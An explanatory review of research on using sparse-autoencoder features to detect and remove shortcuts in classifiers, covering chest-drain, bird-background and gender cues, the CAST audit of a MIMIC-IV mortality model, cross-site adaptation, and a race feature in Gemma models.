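The drain labels came from a detector because CheXpert doesn't record drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) gives an idea of how hard drains are to detect. Its drain classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers discarded every image on which it was uncertain. If the labels in the Goodfire experiment contain similar errors, some patients in the "no drain" groups had drains, and the accuracies differ less between groups than they would with correct labels.

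The general prompt also contained hints, since it listed medical devices, image borders, burned-in text and patient positioning as examples of spurious cues and described what real evidence of pneumothorax looks like. Research papers have described the drain shortcut since 2019, so the language model's training data probably included descriptions of it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can recognize a familiar kind of shortcut in a picture, which is useful but easier than identifying a new one.

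Another limitation is that the search did not use the classifier, so it would have produced the same list for a classifier that ignored drains. The evidence that the classifier relied on drains comes from the group accuracies, which required drain labels. There is no such evidence for the leads, text and borders, so the number of false alarms among the 38 features is unknown.

The repair step has stronger support from another experiment in the same study. Fel and colleagues trained a network on 2,066 pictures to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background always matched the bird in these pictures, but the test used 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, and the penalties raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. The researchers computed the background direction from 64 birds shown on both backgrounds, so they didn't have to search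 for it.

It also revealed two problems that the frozen network in the drain experiment had avoided. When the whole network could change during training and the penalized direction stayed fixed, the network began to encode the background along a different direction. The researchers dealt with this by recomputing the direction every 100 steps. The second problem was choosing which direction to penalize. In a test with a frozen network, penalizing the difference between average activations gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, while penalizing the direction of a trained probe gave about 80%. A probe learns the combination of activations that best detects the background, which may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the background changes.

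### Gender as a shortcut for profession

Marks and colleagues introduced the idea of repairing a classifier by judging its dictionary features, and called their method SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

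The classifier mostly learned gender. On the balanced test data, its output matched the person's gender in 87.4% of cases and the profession in only 61.9%. Marks and colleagues then ablated the 55 features they had rejected by hand. They had ranked features by estimated effect on the output, so their search tested whether the classifier relied on a feature, not only whether it encoded it.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
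|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 single neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by hand worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. It worked far better than removing individual neurons, which the researchers found almost impossible to interpret. The method needed no labeled examples of male nurses or female professors. However, the people who judged the features had planted the shortcut themselves and knew what to look for.

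*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too easy to validate the method. Ten of the 55 features came from the start of the network, where it has only looked up each word separately. Ablating those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, while ablating the other 45 gave 58.5%. The post also reports training a new classifier on the biographies after deleting pronouns and gendered titles. This approach needs no dictionary and reached 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with further training.

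Someone must suspect that the classifier relies on gender before they can delete the right words, and inspecting the features can raise that suspicion. But a simple list of the words with the most influence on the classifier would probably have raised it too. The result may carry over to fixed template headers in clinical notes, which also consist of particular words. It is weaker evidence about cues spread over a whole note, such as how much of the text is copied.

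Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the method to compare dictionaries, scoring each by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

By this formula, the hand-chosen features in the table score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The automated judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often gave a score of zero to features that were related to gender or profession. Its agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after the researchers adjusted the prompt on 60 labeled examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model and newer judges may do better, but gender and profession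 are far simpler concepts than most in a medical record.

In concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), the researcher identifies unwanted directions and removes them from the activations during training instead of afterward, so the model can't learn to depend on them. The Alignment Forum post lists this method among the follow-ups to SHIFT that had promising results on more complex datasets, but still describes the settings as "fairly toy". Fel and colleagues point out that such ablation applies the same rule to every input, whereas their penalty can be limited to inputs where a certain feature is active.

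### Finding the features with a few labels

When the shortcut is known, a few labeled examples can replace the judge. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) label a small number of images by whether the cue is present. They compute how strongly each dictionary feature correlates with the cue, set the most correlated 1% to zero, and pass the reconstructed activations to the unchanged classifier.

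They tested this on the bird pictures and on a set of skin lesion pictures in which colored bandages appear next to 50% of benign lesions but only 0.5% of malignant ones. They compared it with deep feature reweighting, which retrains the classifier's last layer on the labeled images. The table shows worst-group accuracy for two image networks, with 25 or 200 labeled images from each of the four groups.

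| Task and network | No repair | Features muted, 25 labels | Reweighting, 25 labels | Features muted, 200 labels | Reweighting, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

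On ResNet50, the dictionary method helped most when labels were scarce, and its advantage nearly disappeared with 200 labels per group. On AlexNet, reweighting did better than the dictionary method on birds at every label count, and on skin lesions once there were enough labels. The dictionary method also worked when all the labeled images came from one class. With only benign lesions labeled, worst-group accuracy for ResNet50 was still 74.3%. This could help in medicine, where images of malignant lesions without the usual cue may be rare.

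These results don't show that the muted features represented only the bandage or the background. For ResNet50 on birds, accuracy rose sharply when the researchers muted the first few features, then stayed about the same until they had muted more than 70% of the dictionary. Because accuracy barely differed between muting 1% and 70% of the features, it can't confirm that the selection was precise.

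### Finding the features without labels

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, a method for models that classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions of each class. DIAL needs no labeled images, but the user must name the spurious attributes, such as "male" and "female" for a model that predicts hair color. It selects features that are more active on images matching a named attribute and whose directions are similar to the representation of that name. It then removes those directions from the representations of images that the model has probably misclassified.

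A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need the names. It first finds the features whose removal would change the model's prediction for an image. It then looks at images that seem out of place in their predicted class, for example because most similar images received a different prediction. It labels the features that most often determine the predictions for these images as spurious, without using a person or language model to judge them.

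| Worst-group accuracy | Before | DIAL (attributes named) | DIAL+ (no names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| Hair color, larger model | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Birds, larger model | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Birds, smaller model | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |

On skin lesions, hair color and the larger bird model, DIAL+ did nearly as well without the names as DIAL did with them. On the smaller bird model, DIAL+ achieved almost nothing, while a method that only averages text descriptions, without any dictionary, reached 60.3%. The gain on COVID-19 X-rays, from 44.8% to 48.3%, may come from a single patient, because these figures match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29.

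The repair's success depended heavily on the type of sparse autoencoder. With two other types, worst-group accuracy on the COVID-19 X-rays fell to 20.7% and 34.5%, below the unrepaired model's 44.8%. A developer without group labels would not have noticed that the repair had made the model worse.

DIAL+ also assumes that the features that decide the prediction for out-of-place images are shortcuts, which may not hold elsewhere. In a hospital, an out-of-place image may come from a patient with an unusual form of the disease. The deciding feature could then be the best evidence available, and DIAL+ would remove it.

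### Scoring the search itself

Two studies that don't use a sparse autoencoder come closer to measuring detection, because they first establish what each model had learned.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, planted five possible shortcuts in sound recordings. For example, all their training clips of applause also contained laughter. For each target sound, they trained one classifier on clips with the extra sound and another on clips without it. They then tested the first classifier on clips with and without the extra sound. Four of the five classifiers trained with an extra sound did significantly worse without it, by 8 to 27 percentage points. The fifth was trained on dog clips that all contained a clock, but it did equally well without the clock, so a perfect correlation in the training data had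 not produced a shortcut.

The search masks short stretches of a clip to find which ones influence the classifier, has six audio models describe those stretches, and keeps the descriptions that at least three models agree on. It clearly named laughter, male speech and speaking, three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, wind in clips of birds, it produced only "continuous sound". It did not report a clock for the classifier that had not learned that shortcut, or any of the planted sounds for the classifiers trained without them.

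The clean classifiers produced some unexpected descriptions, including "beep" and "explosion" for applause. The researchers attribute "explosion" to an audio model misidentifying applause, and suspect that "beep" came from music cut off abruptly. They see such findings partly as a strength, since the method might reveal shortcuts nobody planted. But without a separate test of whether the classifiers rely on these sounds, the findings could equally be false alarms.

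In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly the planted cue correlated with the label. They trained a model that handles images and text, using simple pictures with eight pairs of properties, such as red or green and square or circle, at five levels of correlation. They then changed each property in the pictures to measure how much the model relied on it.

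The search method starts with a long list of words. A separate model rates how well each word fits each image, and a linear formula turns these ratings into a direction in the activations of the model under study. The method then ranks words by the slope of the model's output along their directions. The slopes tracked the measured effects for six of the eight pairs, with correlations above 0.6, but not for the two pairs about position (left or right, top or bottom).

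In the most useful comparison for dictionary audits, Janizek and colleagues reversed a correlation. They trained models on images in which a property went with the negative label, then ran the search on images in which it went with the positive label. The slope method correctly identified the direction of the property's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method based only on which properties accompany the model's predictions. An audit that ranks features by association alone could therefore be badly misleading if its images come from a different hospital than the training data.

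### What a planted shortcut can measure

By planting shortcuts, experimenters can measure a method's recall, the share of real shortcuts it finds, but only for shortcuts like the planted ones. Finding one shortcut in one attempt rules out only a recall below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a recall above 90% would take 29 successes in 29 attempts. Both figures assume that experimenters draw their cues at random from those that matter in practice, but they actually choose cues that are easy to recognize, such as drains, bandages, backgrounds and gendered words.

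Many shortcuts would be harder to spot. COVID-19 datasets differ in contrast and sharpness across the whole image, so a feature that responded to these differences might highlight ordinary tissue. A judge who saw only the highlighted areas could easily think the feature responded to anatomy. People also already agree on whether a planted cue is spurious. A chest drain is clearly not evidence of an untreated collapsed lung, but it is harder to decide whether a template is spurious because it may identify either a hospital or a high-risk ward.

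Most of these experiments also make the correlation perfect or nearly so, which puts the cue at the top of any list ranked by association with the label. A feature that is active exactly when a drain is present separates the Goodfire training images with an AUROC of 1. A more ordinary cue, present in 30% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without, would have an AUROC of 0.55 by the single-cue formula. With 1,152 images and 12,288 features, around 40 features could be that far from 0.5 by chance alone, and many more would be that far from it because they respond to real signs of disease. A list cut off at 120 features could easily leave this cue out, and the language model would then never receive it.

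## An audit of documentation artifacts in a hospital mortality model

Nobody plants the shortcuts in real hospital notes, so an audit of such notes has no list of known shortcuts to check its findings against. Mu and Chen have come closest to auditing a model for hospital templates. Their method, Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning (CAST), uses a language model to identify dictionary features that respond to the formatting of notes, and removes those features while training another model to predict deaths. Predictions improved in most of the versions they tried. But the study doesn't show that the model trained without CAST relied on templates, or that the one trained with it would do better at another hospital.

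### The task and the models

*LCD Benchmark* (Yoon, Chen and colleagues) uses 49,832 discharge notes on 39,705 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. The task is to predict from a note whether the patient died within 30 days of leaving the hospital. The benchmark excludes patients who died in the hospital or went to a hospice. Dates of death come from a state registry instead of billing data, which should avoid most of the label leakage that diagnosis codes cause. Of the notes, 1,830 (3.7%) belong to patients who died, and about 270 of those are in the test set.

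The median note has 1,687 words, too long for many language models to read at once. Mu and Chen used two models that other researchers had trained on hospital notes: ClinicalBERT, which reads 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which reads 4,096. They split each note into overlapping chunks, ran the model on each chunk, and combined the results into one prediction.

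The audit used sparse autoencoders trained on each model's activations at layers 8 and 11, using 200,000 notes from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Each dictionary had 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active on a token. The audit compared the TopK rule with two variants. One, the Matryoshka autoencoder, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the first features tend to capture broad concepts and the later ones details.

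### Choosing and removing the artifact features

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, labeled each feature using the ten excerpts that activated it most. It described the feature, assigned it to one of seven categories, such as "clinical", "demographic" or "formatting artifact", and decided whether it was related to mortality. Mu and Chen ran this step three times and removed a feature only if it was labeled a formatting or de-identification artifact and unrelated to mortality in all three runs. About half of the features labeled as artifacts in at least one run met this standard.

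The rule protects against erratic answers, but the same mistake could occur in all three runs because they used the same model, instructions and excerpts. No clinician checked the labels. The judge also applied a lenient standard for what counts as related to mortality. It labeled 79% of the features in the layer 11 TopK dictionary for ClinicalBERT that way, which exempted them from removal.

The removal step is the ablation formula applied to a whole set of features A at every token t:

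h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σ zₜⱼdⱼ, summed over the features j in A

Mu and Chen froze the layers below this point and trained the layers above it with the subtraction in place, so the upper layers had to learn the task without those contributions. But they could still use any trace of the formatting that the dictionary had missed or that other features encoded.

### Which artifacts the study covers

Mu and Chen's examples include line breaks, semicolons and other list marks, the transition between a "response" and a "plan" section, tick-box answers such as "(x) yes", and stock phrases that refer the reader to another part of the note. They also include the placeholders that replaced names and dates when the database's creators anonymized the notes.

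Some of these may carry medical information. The excerpt for the tick-box feature records whether staff had considered certain services, which could depend on how sick the patient was.

The placeholder features probably had little effect on the main task. The listed features respond to placeholders written with square brackets and asterisks, but according to MIMIC's documentation, notes in MIMIC-IV use three underscores instead. The bracketed form comes from MIMIC-III, which supplied 120,000 of the 200,000 notes used to train the dictionaries. A model that reads only MIMIC-IV notes would rarely, if ever, activate such a feature.

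Mu and Chen list institution-specific patterns in billing codes among the shortcuts that worry them, but none of the seven categories covers these patterns. CAST would keep a feature for "acute kidney failure" even if a coding program had made the phrase more common, because ten excerpts don't show which hospital or year they come from.

### Uneven results

This table shows the AUROC on MIMIC-IV test notes. The third column gives the results of a simpler alternative, in which Mu and Chen deleted the artifacts from the text before training and trained without a dictionary.

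| Model and layer | Ordinary training | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

The largest gain was for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, where AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artifacts from the text gave 0.855, about nine-tenths of that gain. In the other three rows, deletion did slightly or clearly worse than ordinary training. It isn't obvious why deletion helped ClinicalBERT so much in one row and not at all in the next. The two rows differ in how many layers were trained and possibly in which artifacts were deleted, but chance differences between training runs could also explain the result.

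CAST raised AUROC in all eight ClinicalBERT versions but only three of the eight Longformer versions, counting the third type of autoencoder and some additional tests at layer 4. Longformer got worse on several measures with the Matryoshka dictionary at layer 11. For example, its F1 score fell from 0.329 to 0.276 with the decision threshold chosen on validation data.

Mu and Chen tested the eight CAST results in the table against ordinary training by redrawing the test notes at random 10,000 times. The gain in AUROC was statistically significant in four cases. In the same test, none of the gains in area under the precision-recall curve were significant. This measure depends on how many of the patients ranked as high-risk die, and is often more informative than AUROC when deaths are rare. They did not test CAST against deletion. With about 270 deaths, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error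 of roughly 0.015. Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise, but a difference of 0.003 is still too small to be strong evidence that one is better.

Redrawing the test notes also doesn't measure random variation in training, and every reported run used the same random seed. Mu and Chen varied the size and sparsity of the layer 11 dictionary for ClinicalBERT, and all five versions scored between 0.850 and 0.858, which is some evidence that the gain doesn't depend on one dictionary that did well by chance. But all five gains are measured against a single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, all five are too large. The baseline ranged from 0.825 to 0.842 depending on how many of ClinicalBERT's layers were trained, a spread almost as large as most of the gains.

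The most consistent improvement was in calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual death rates. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), improved significantly in seven of the eight cases. However, a model that ignored the notes and predicted a 3.6% risk for everyone would score 0.035, better than any model in the study, including the best CAST version at 0.051. Mu and Chen had given deaths about 26 times as much weight as survivals during training, which makes predicted risks far too high. The usual remedy is to rescale the probabilities on validation data, which does not involve artifacts.

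All of these models have low F1 scores on this task. Yoon and colleagues got 0.272 from a model that only counts words and 0.322 from GPT-4, now an old model, without training it on the task. The best CAST version reached 0.341 with a threshold chosen on validation data, compared with 0.329 for the same Longformer model after ordinary training.

### Why better scores at the same hospital don't show that a shortcut is gone

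Removing the template features raised ClinicalBERT's score on this hospital's test notes. If the model had relied on a template that predicted death there, removing those features should have lowered the score or, at best, left it unchanged.

A more likely explanation is that the removed features mostly added noise. The model had fewer than 1,600 deaths to learn from, so it could easily pick up chance links between, say, semicolons and survival. Removing the semicolon feature prevents that and helps on new notes from any hospital. A shortcut may also have kept the model from learning better evidence, in which case removing it could help even at the same hospital. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

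Mu and Chen also ran an ablation experiment to check that the choice of features mattered. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, they blocked either artifact features or an equal number of mortality-related features. Blocking the artifact features improved F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, while blocking the mortality-related features made both worse. So the judge's labels do separate useful features from less useful ones, and the gain doesn't come from removing just any features.

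But removing medical information from a model that predicts death should make its predictions worse. A stricter comparison would block random features that are active as often as the artifact features. If that helped as much as blocking the artifact features, the benefit would come from having fewer inputs to overfit, not from removing artifacts in particular.

The most direct way to test reliance on formatting would be to change the line breaks or headers in a note, leave the medical content alone, and compare how much the prediction changes in the ordinary model and the CAST model. Mu and Chen don't report such a test. They do show one note for which suppression corrected a confident false alarm, but we can't tell from one chosen case how often this happens.

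### Odd entries in the audit trail

CAST also produces a list of the features behind each prediction. It estimates how much feature j contributes to the predicted log odds of death:

Aⱼ = Σ zₜⱼ(gₜ · dⱼ), summed over the tokens t

Here gₜ is the slope of the log odds with respect to the activations at token t. This is the slope calculation described earlier, which ranks features almost exactly as true ablation does (a correlation of 0.976). Its estimates of effect size were less accurate, with an average error of 38% of the average effect. A positive estimate means the feature raises the predicted risk.

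Mu and Chen averaged these values over the test notes where each feature was active. The table shows some of the strongest features for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, from two of the three types of autoencoder.

| Label from the language model | Text that activates the feature | Average effect on log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | "abd: soft, nt, nd, normal" | +0.21 |
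| Palliative care | "second round of palliative chemo" | +0.18 |
| Worsening or new symptoms | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage" | +0.15 |
| Improvement of clinical conditions | "has improved since admission" | +0.09 |
| Presence or absence of major procedures | "major surgical or invasive procedure:" | −0.12 |
| Able to walk independently | "activity status: ambulatory - independent" | −0.29 |

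Unlike palliative care and independent walking, the top entry doesn't make sense. A soft abdomen that isn't tender or distended ("nt, nd") is a normal finding, yet this feature multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.23. It appears in the full list in the appendix but not in the main text, where the list of features that raise the risk begins with palliative care.

Several explanations are possible. Doctors may write out a full abdominal examination mainly for certain patients or on certain wards. The phrase may belong to an examination template that one team uses. Or the feature may overlap with others that lower the risk, so that only their sum is meaningful. An auditor could start by comparing death rates within each ward for patients with and without the phrase in their notes.

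The third entry appears to be leftover boilerplate. Discharge instructions typically list a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage as warning signs to watch for at home. The main text calls this feature "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of a chronic lung disease. A doctor reading the audit trail would think the model had detected lung disease, when it may only have detected standard discharge instructions.

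The wrong name came from a step meant to stop the judge from inventing diagnosis codes. Mu and Chen made it choose from a list of real codes retrieved with its own search terms, but a real code can still be a poor fit for the feature. One of the features for independent walking received R26.89, a code for abnormal gait.

The procedure entry is a section header, but the judge classified it as a clinical concept. The walking feature is harder to classify because a patient's ability to walk is real evidence about mortality risk, but the feature responds to a fixed field in this hospital's discharge form. At a hospital that describes mobility in different words, the feature might not activate, and the model would then overestimate the risk for patients who walk well.

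The published values also describe the model after suppression. The same calculation on the ordinary model would have shown how much the line breaks and list marks had influenced its predictions, which is the main thing an audit for shortcuts should measure.

### A second database from the same hospital

Mu and Chen also tested their models, without further training, on 42,548 discharge notes from MIMIC-III and found a similar pattern. With the TopK dictionary, CAST raised ClinicalBERT's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.842 at layer 11 and from 0.803 to 0.828 at layer 8. For Longformer, it made little difference at layer 11 (0.848 to 0.853) and slightly lowered the score at layer 8 (0.850 to 0.843).

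MIMIC-III goes back to 2001, and its notes differ in templates, doctors and record software, so the test may show something about changes over time. It can't show whether CAST helps at other hospitals, because both databases come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and any documentation habit that persisted there would help the model on both.

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also share patients. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, explain that both contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012, under different patient numbers that can't be linked. They therefore released a version of MIMIC-III without the patients who also appear in MIMIC-IV. Mu and Chen don't mention using it or removing the overlap in another way, so their model may have trained on some of the MIMIC-III notes they tested it on. However, the smaller version overrepresents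 deaths, because patients who survived were more likely to return, appear in MIMIC-IV and therefore be removed.

Models trained the ordinary way lost only 0.005 to 0.021 in AUROC on MIMIC-III. They may not have depended much on the templates that had changed, or the overlap may have hidden a larger drop.

Mu and Chen acknowledge that both databases come from one institution and that MIMIC-III does not test distribution shift. They call CAST a research-stage framework, not a clinical model. They want clinicians to validate the labels and warn that features related to artifacts or workflow may carry valid clinical information or correlate with patients' demographics. They therefore recommend expert review of the removed features and separate tests for patient subgroups before any clinical use.

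### Comparing features with records of where the data came from

The judge in CAST used only excerpts, but in *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) also used information about how each entry was recorded. They trained a small model on the dated diagnoses of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and cataloged 7,712 dictionary features.

One feature was active almost entirely on self-reported diagnoses, mostly those dated July 1, which seems to be a placeholder for an unknown date. When the researchers moved such events to June 15, the feature switched off every time, and when they moved other events to July 1, it switched on in 90.6% of cases. These edits confirm that the feature responds to the date, but they don't show whether the model's predictions depend on the feature.

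In a second experiment, a classifier used the model's activations to identify patients with treatment-resistant depression. Antal and colleagues showed ten influential features. Most were medical, such as anxiety (weight +0.069), but one reflected diagnoses recorded in primary care (−0.057) and another reflected events dated from 1997 to 2005 (+0.050). A feature for where or when a diagnosis was recorded can therefore weigh nearly as much as a feature for a disease. The primary care feature appeared in only one of three independently trained dictionaries, so an audit with a single dictionary could have missed it.

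Antal and colleagues also calculated how often a feature should occur in a given context if it responded only to the diagnosis:

expected share = Σ (share of the feature's activation on diagnosis d) × (share of d's records in that context)

Adding a column for the hospital to the same comparison could help find the billing habits that CAST ignores. Suppose a feature is active only on "acute kidney failure", and 60% of all mentions of that diagnosis come from hospital A. If 90% of the feature's activation comes from hospital A, the 30-point excess suggests that the feature responds to something about the hospital as well as to the disease. The cause could be a documentation habit or sicker patients.

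### ExtraCare and differences between sites

*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ExtraCare, a method that uses the data's origin in training. ExtraCare predicts a patient's next diagnoses from earlier diagnosis codes, without using notes. It starts with labeled records from one group of sites (the source) and unlabeled records from another (the target).

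The model turns each patient's history into a vector v, and a sparse autoencoder produces a reconstruction v̂. ExtraCare then splits off the part of v that points in a different direction from the reconstruction:

z = v − αv̂, with α = ⟨v, v̂⟩ / ⟨v̂, v̂⟩

For example, if v = (3, 1) and v̂ = (2, 0), then α = 6/4 = 1.5 and z = (0, 1). In practice, ExtraCare computes the inner products after multiplying both vectors by the dictionary's weights, and adds a small constant to the denominator. It trains z to indicate whether a patient comes from the source or target site, and v to predict diagnoses and look similar at both sites. To explain a prediction, Hu and colleagues remove one dictionary feature at a time and record how the predicted diagnoses and the predicted site change.

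ExtraCare was tested on two American datasets. The eICU dataset has intensive care records from 208 hospitals, and OCHIN has records from more than 2,400 community clinics and other facilities. The table shows the AUROC for predicting heart failure at the next visit.

| Source and target | Trained on source only | ExtraCare | Trained on labeled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, different US regions | 0.845 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
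| OCHIN, earlier and later years | 0.914 | 0.955 | 0.972 |
| OCHIN, western and eastern states | 0.901 | 0.945 | 0.963 |

These are large improvements on data from other places, where CAST was never tested. They are probably overstated, because Hu and colleagues kept the version of ExtraCare with the highest F1 score on the test set, while they describe the competing methods as selected on validation data from the source. ExtraCare also needs records from the target sites during training, so its results can't show how a model would perform at a hospital whose records weren't used in training.

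Differences between sites can carry real information about patients, as can the template that marks a high-risk ward. Hu and colleagues trained a model on primary care patients, adapted it to specialized clinics, and then removed the site-specific information, z, when making predictions. The share of patients' next diagnoses that were among the model's top five guesses fell from 79.9% to 66.3% in mental health clinics and from 77.1% to 68.4% in school-based clinics.

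ExtraCare can't separate such information from documentation habits. Its dictionary features for anxiety and depression differed between sites, and Hu and colleagues suggest screening, access to care and coding preferences as possible reasons. The patients may also differ. All of these affect the codes in the same way, and the model receives only the codes.

### A test across several hospitals

A test of whether feature inspection finds hospital shortcuts would combine the notes in CAST with the separate sites in ExtraCare. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, show that part of this is feasible. They trained a language model on 222,824 admission notes to predict readmission within 30 days and scored it separately at four hospitals. It did worse at hospitals that had supplied fewer notes. But all four hospitals were in the training data and belonged to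 one health system, so they may well share templates.

The researchers would need notes from hospitals that use different record software, with each note labeled by hospital, ward, date and, if possible, template. They would keep some hospitals out of all training, including the dictionary's, and out of the choice of settings. They would finalize the list of suspicious features before scoring any notes from those hospitals. Death records should come from a registry, as in the benchmark, so that billing habits can't affect the label.

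They would then compare ordinary training, CAST, deletion of template text, removal of random features that are equally active, and adjustment for the hospital. The pattern across hospitals matters more than any single score:

| What the removed features were | Effect at the training hospitals | Effect at new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that works only at the training hospitals | Score falls or stays the same | Score rises |
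| Noise | Score rises | Score rises by a similar amount |
| Real evidence | Score falls | Score falls |

If AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.85 at the training hospitals after the removal but rose from 0.78 to 0.83 at the new ones, that would be good evidence of a shortcut. The results from Boston fill in only the middle column, and for ClinicalBERT they fit the second row best. A mix of shortcuts and noise would blur the pattern, so the comparison with random features is important.

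Scores alone don't identify the shortcut. To test whether the model relies on a template, researchers could put a note's content into another hospital's template and check whether the predicted risk changes. To test for billing habits, they could compare a kidney failure feature before and after a hospital started a coding program. If the feature becomes more active while laboratory measurements of kidney function stay the same, it is responding at least partly to documentation. If the predicted risk also rises, and falls when the feature is ablated, the model relies on the feature.

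The test would have to be large. At the benchmark's death rate, about 7,400 notes from a hospital would include 270 deaths, and the standard error would still be the 0.015 mentioned above. Each method would also need several training runs with different seeds. Each hospital should be held out in turn, because with only one new hospital, the effect of different templates can't be separated from the effect of different patients.

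## Studies of patient race, answer format and other features in medical models

Other researchers have examined features in medical models without planting a shortcut. Two studies, one on patient race and one on question format, changed the model's input as well as its features, so they also directly measure the model's reliance on race or format. Most of the others catalog what the features respond to and rarely test whether a device, a site or a documentation habit affects the model's predictions.

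### A feature for Black patients

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two small open language models from Google, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They used existing dictionaries with about 16,000 features for each model's middle layer. The public labels for these features did not always fit hospital notes. For example, a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on text about heart valve replacements, so they had another language model write new labels from clinical excerpts.

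To find features linked to race, researchers took one discharge summary from MIMIC-III for each adult patient who reported being Black or White. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each note and trained a linear classifier to predict race from these values. In both models, the feature with the largest weight responds to "African-American". That feature alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model, although only 4.3% of the notes mention race.

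That low percentage doesn't prove that the feature picks up race from the rest of the text, because doctors may mention race mostly for Black patients. If a tenth of the notes were about Black patients and only those notes mentioned race, 43% of Black patients' notes would mention it. By the single-cue formula, the mention alone would give an AUROC of 0.715. If half of the notes were about Black patients, it would give only 0.54. Scoring the feature on notes that don't mention race would test this, but Ahsan and Wallace don't report doing so.

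Some of the excerpts that activate the feature describe conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labor and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). Others describe cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Like the finding that networks can predict race from X-rays, these results show that a model encodes race but not whether it uses that information, so they went on to change the feature's strength.

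### Steering toward "belligerent"

They increased the strength of the race feature r by a multiple α of the highest strength that any feature had on the same input:

z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α · z_max

They then gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked for the patient's race, whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and the reasons. Steering raised the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Under this steering, the 2B model described every patient as Black, and the 9B model did so for 78%. Steering with features for White patients changed the share of "Yes" answers by only −1 point in the 2B model and +9 points in the 9B model.

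None of the models' explanations contained words such as "African", "Black" or "racial". In one example, the steered model wrote "African American" on the line for race, answered "Yes", and justified the answer by citing the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. Someone who read only the explanation would not have known that changing the race feature had produced the answer.

The experiment shows that the answer depends on this feature, but not that it depends on race alone. Because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and police altercations, strengthening it may suggest violence directly. If so, part of the effect is unrelated to the patient's race, and the explanation would have left out less.

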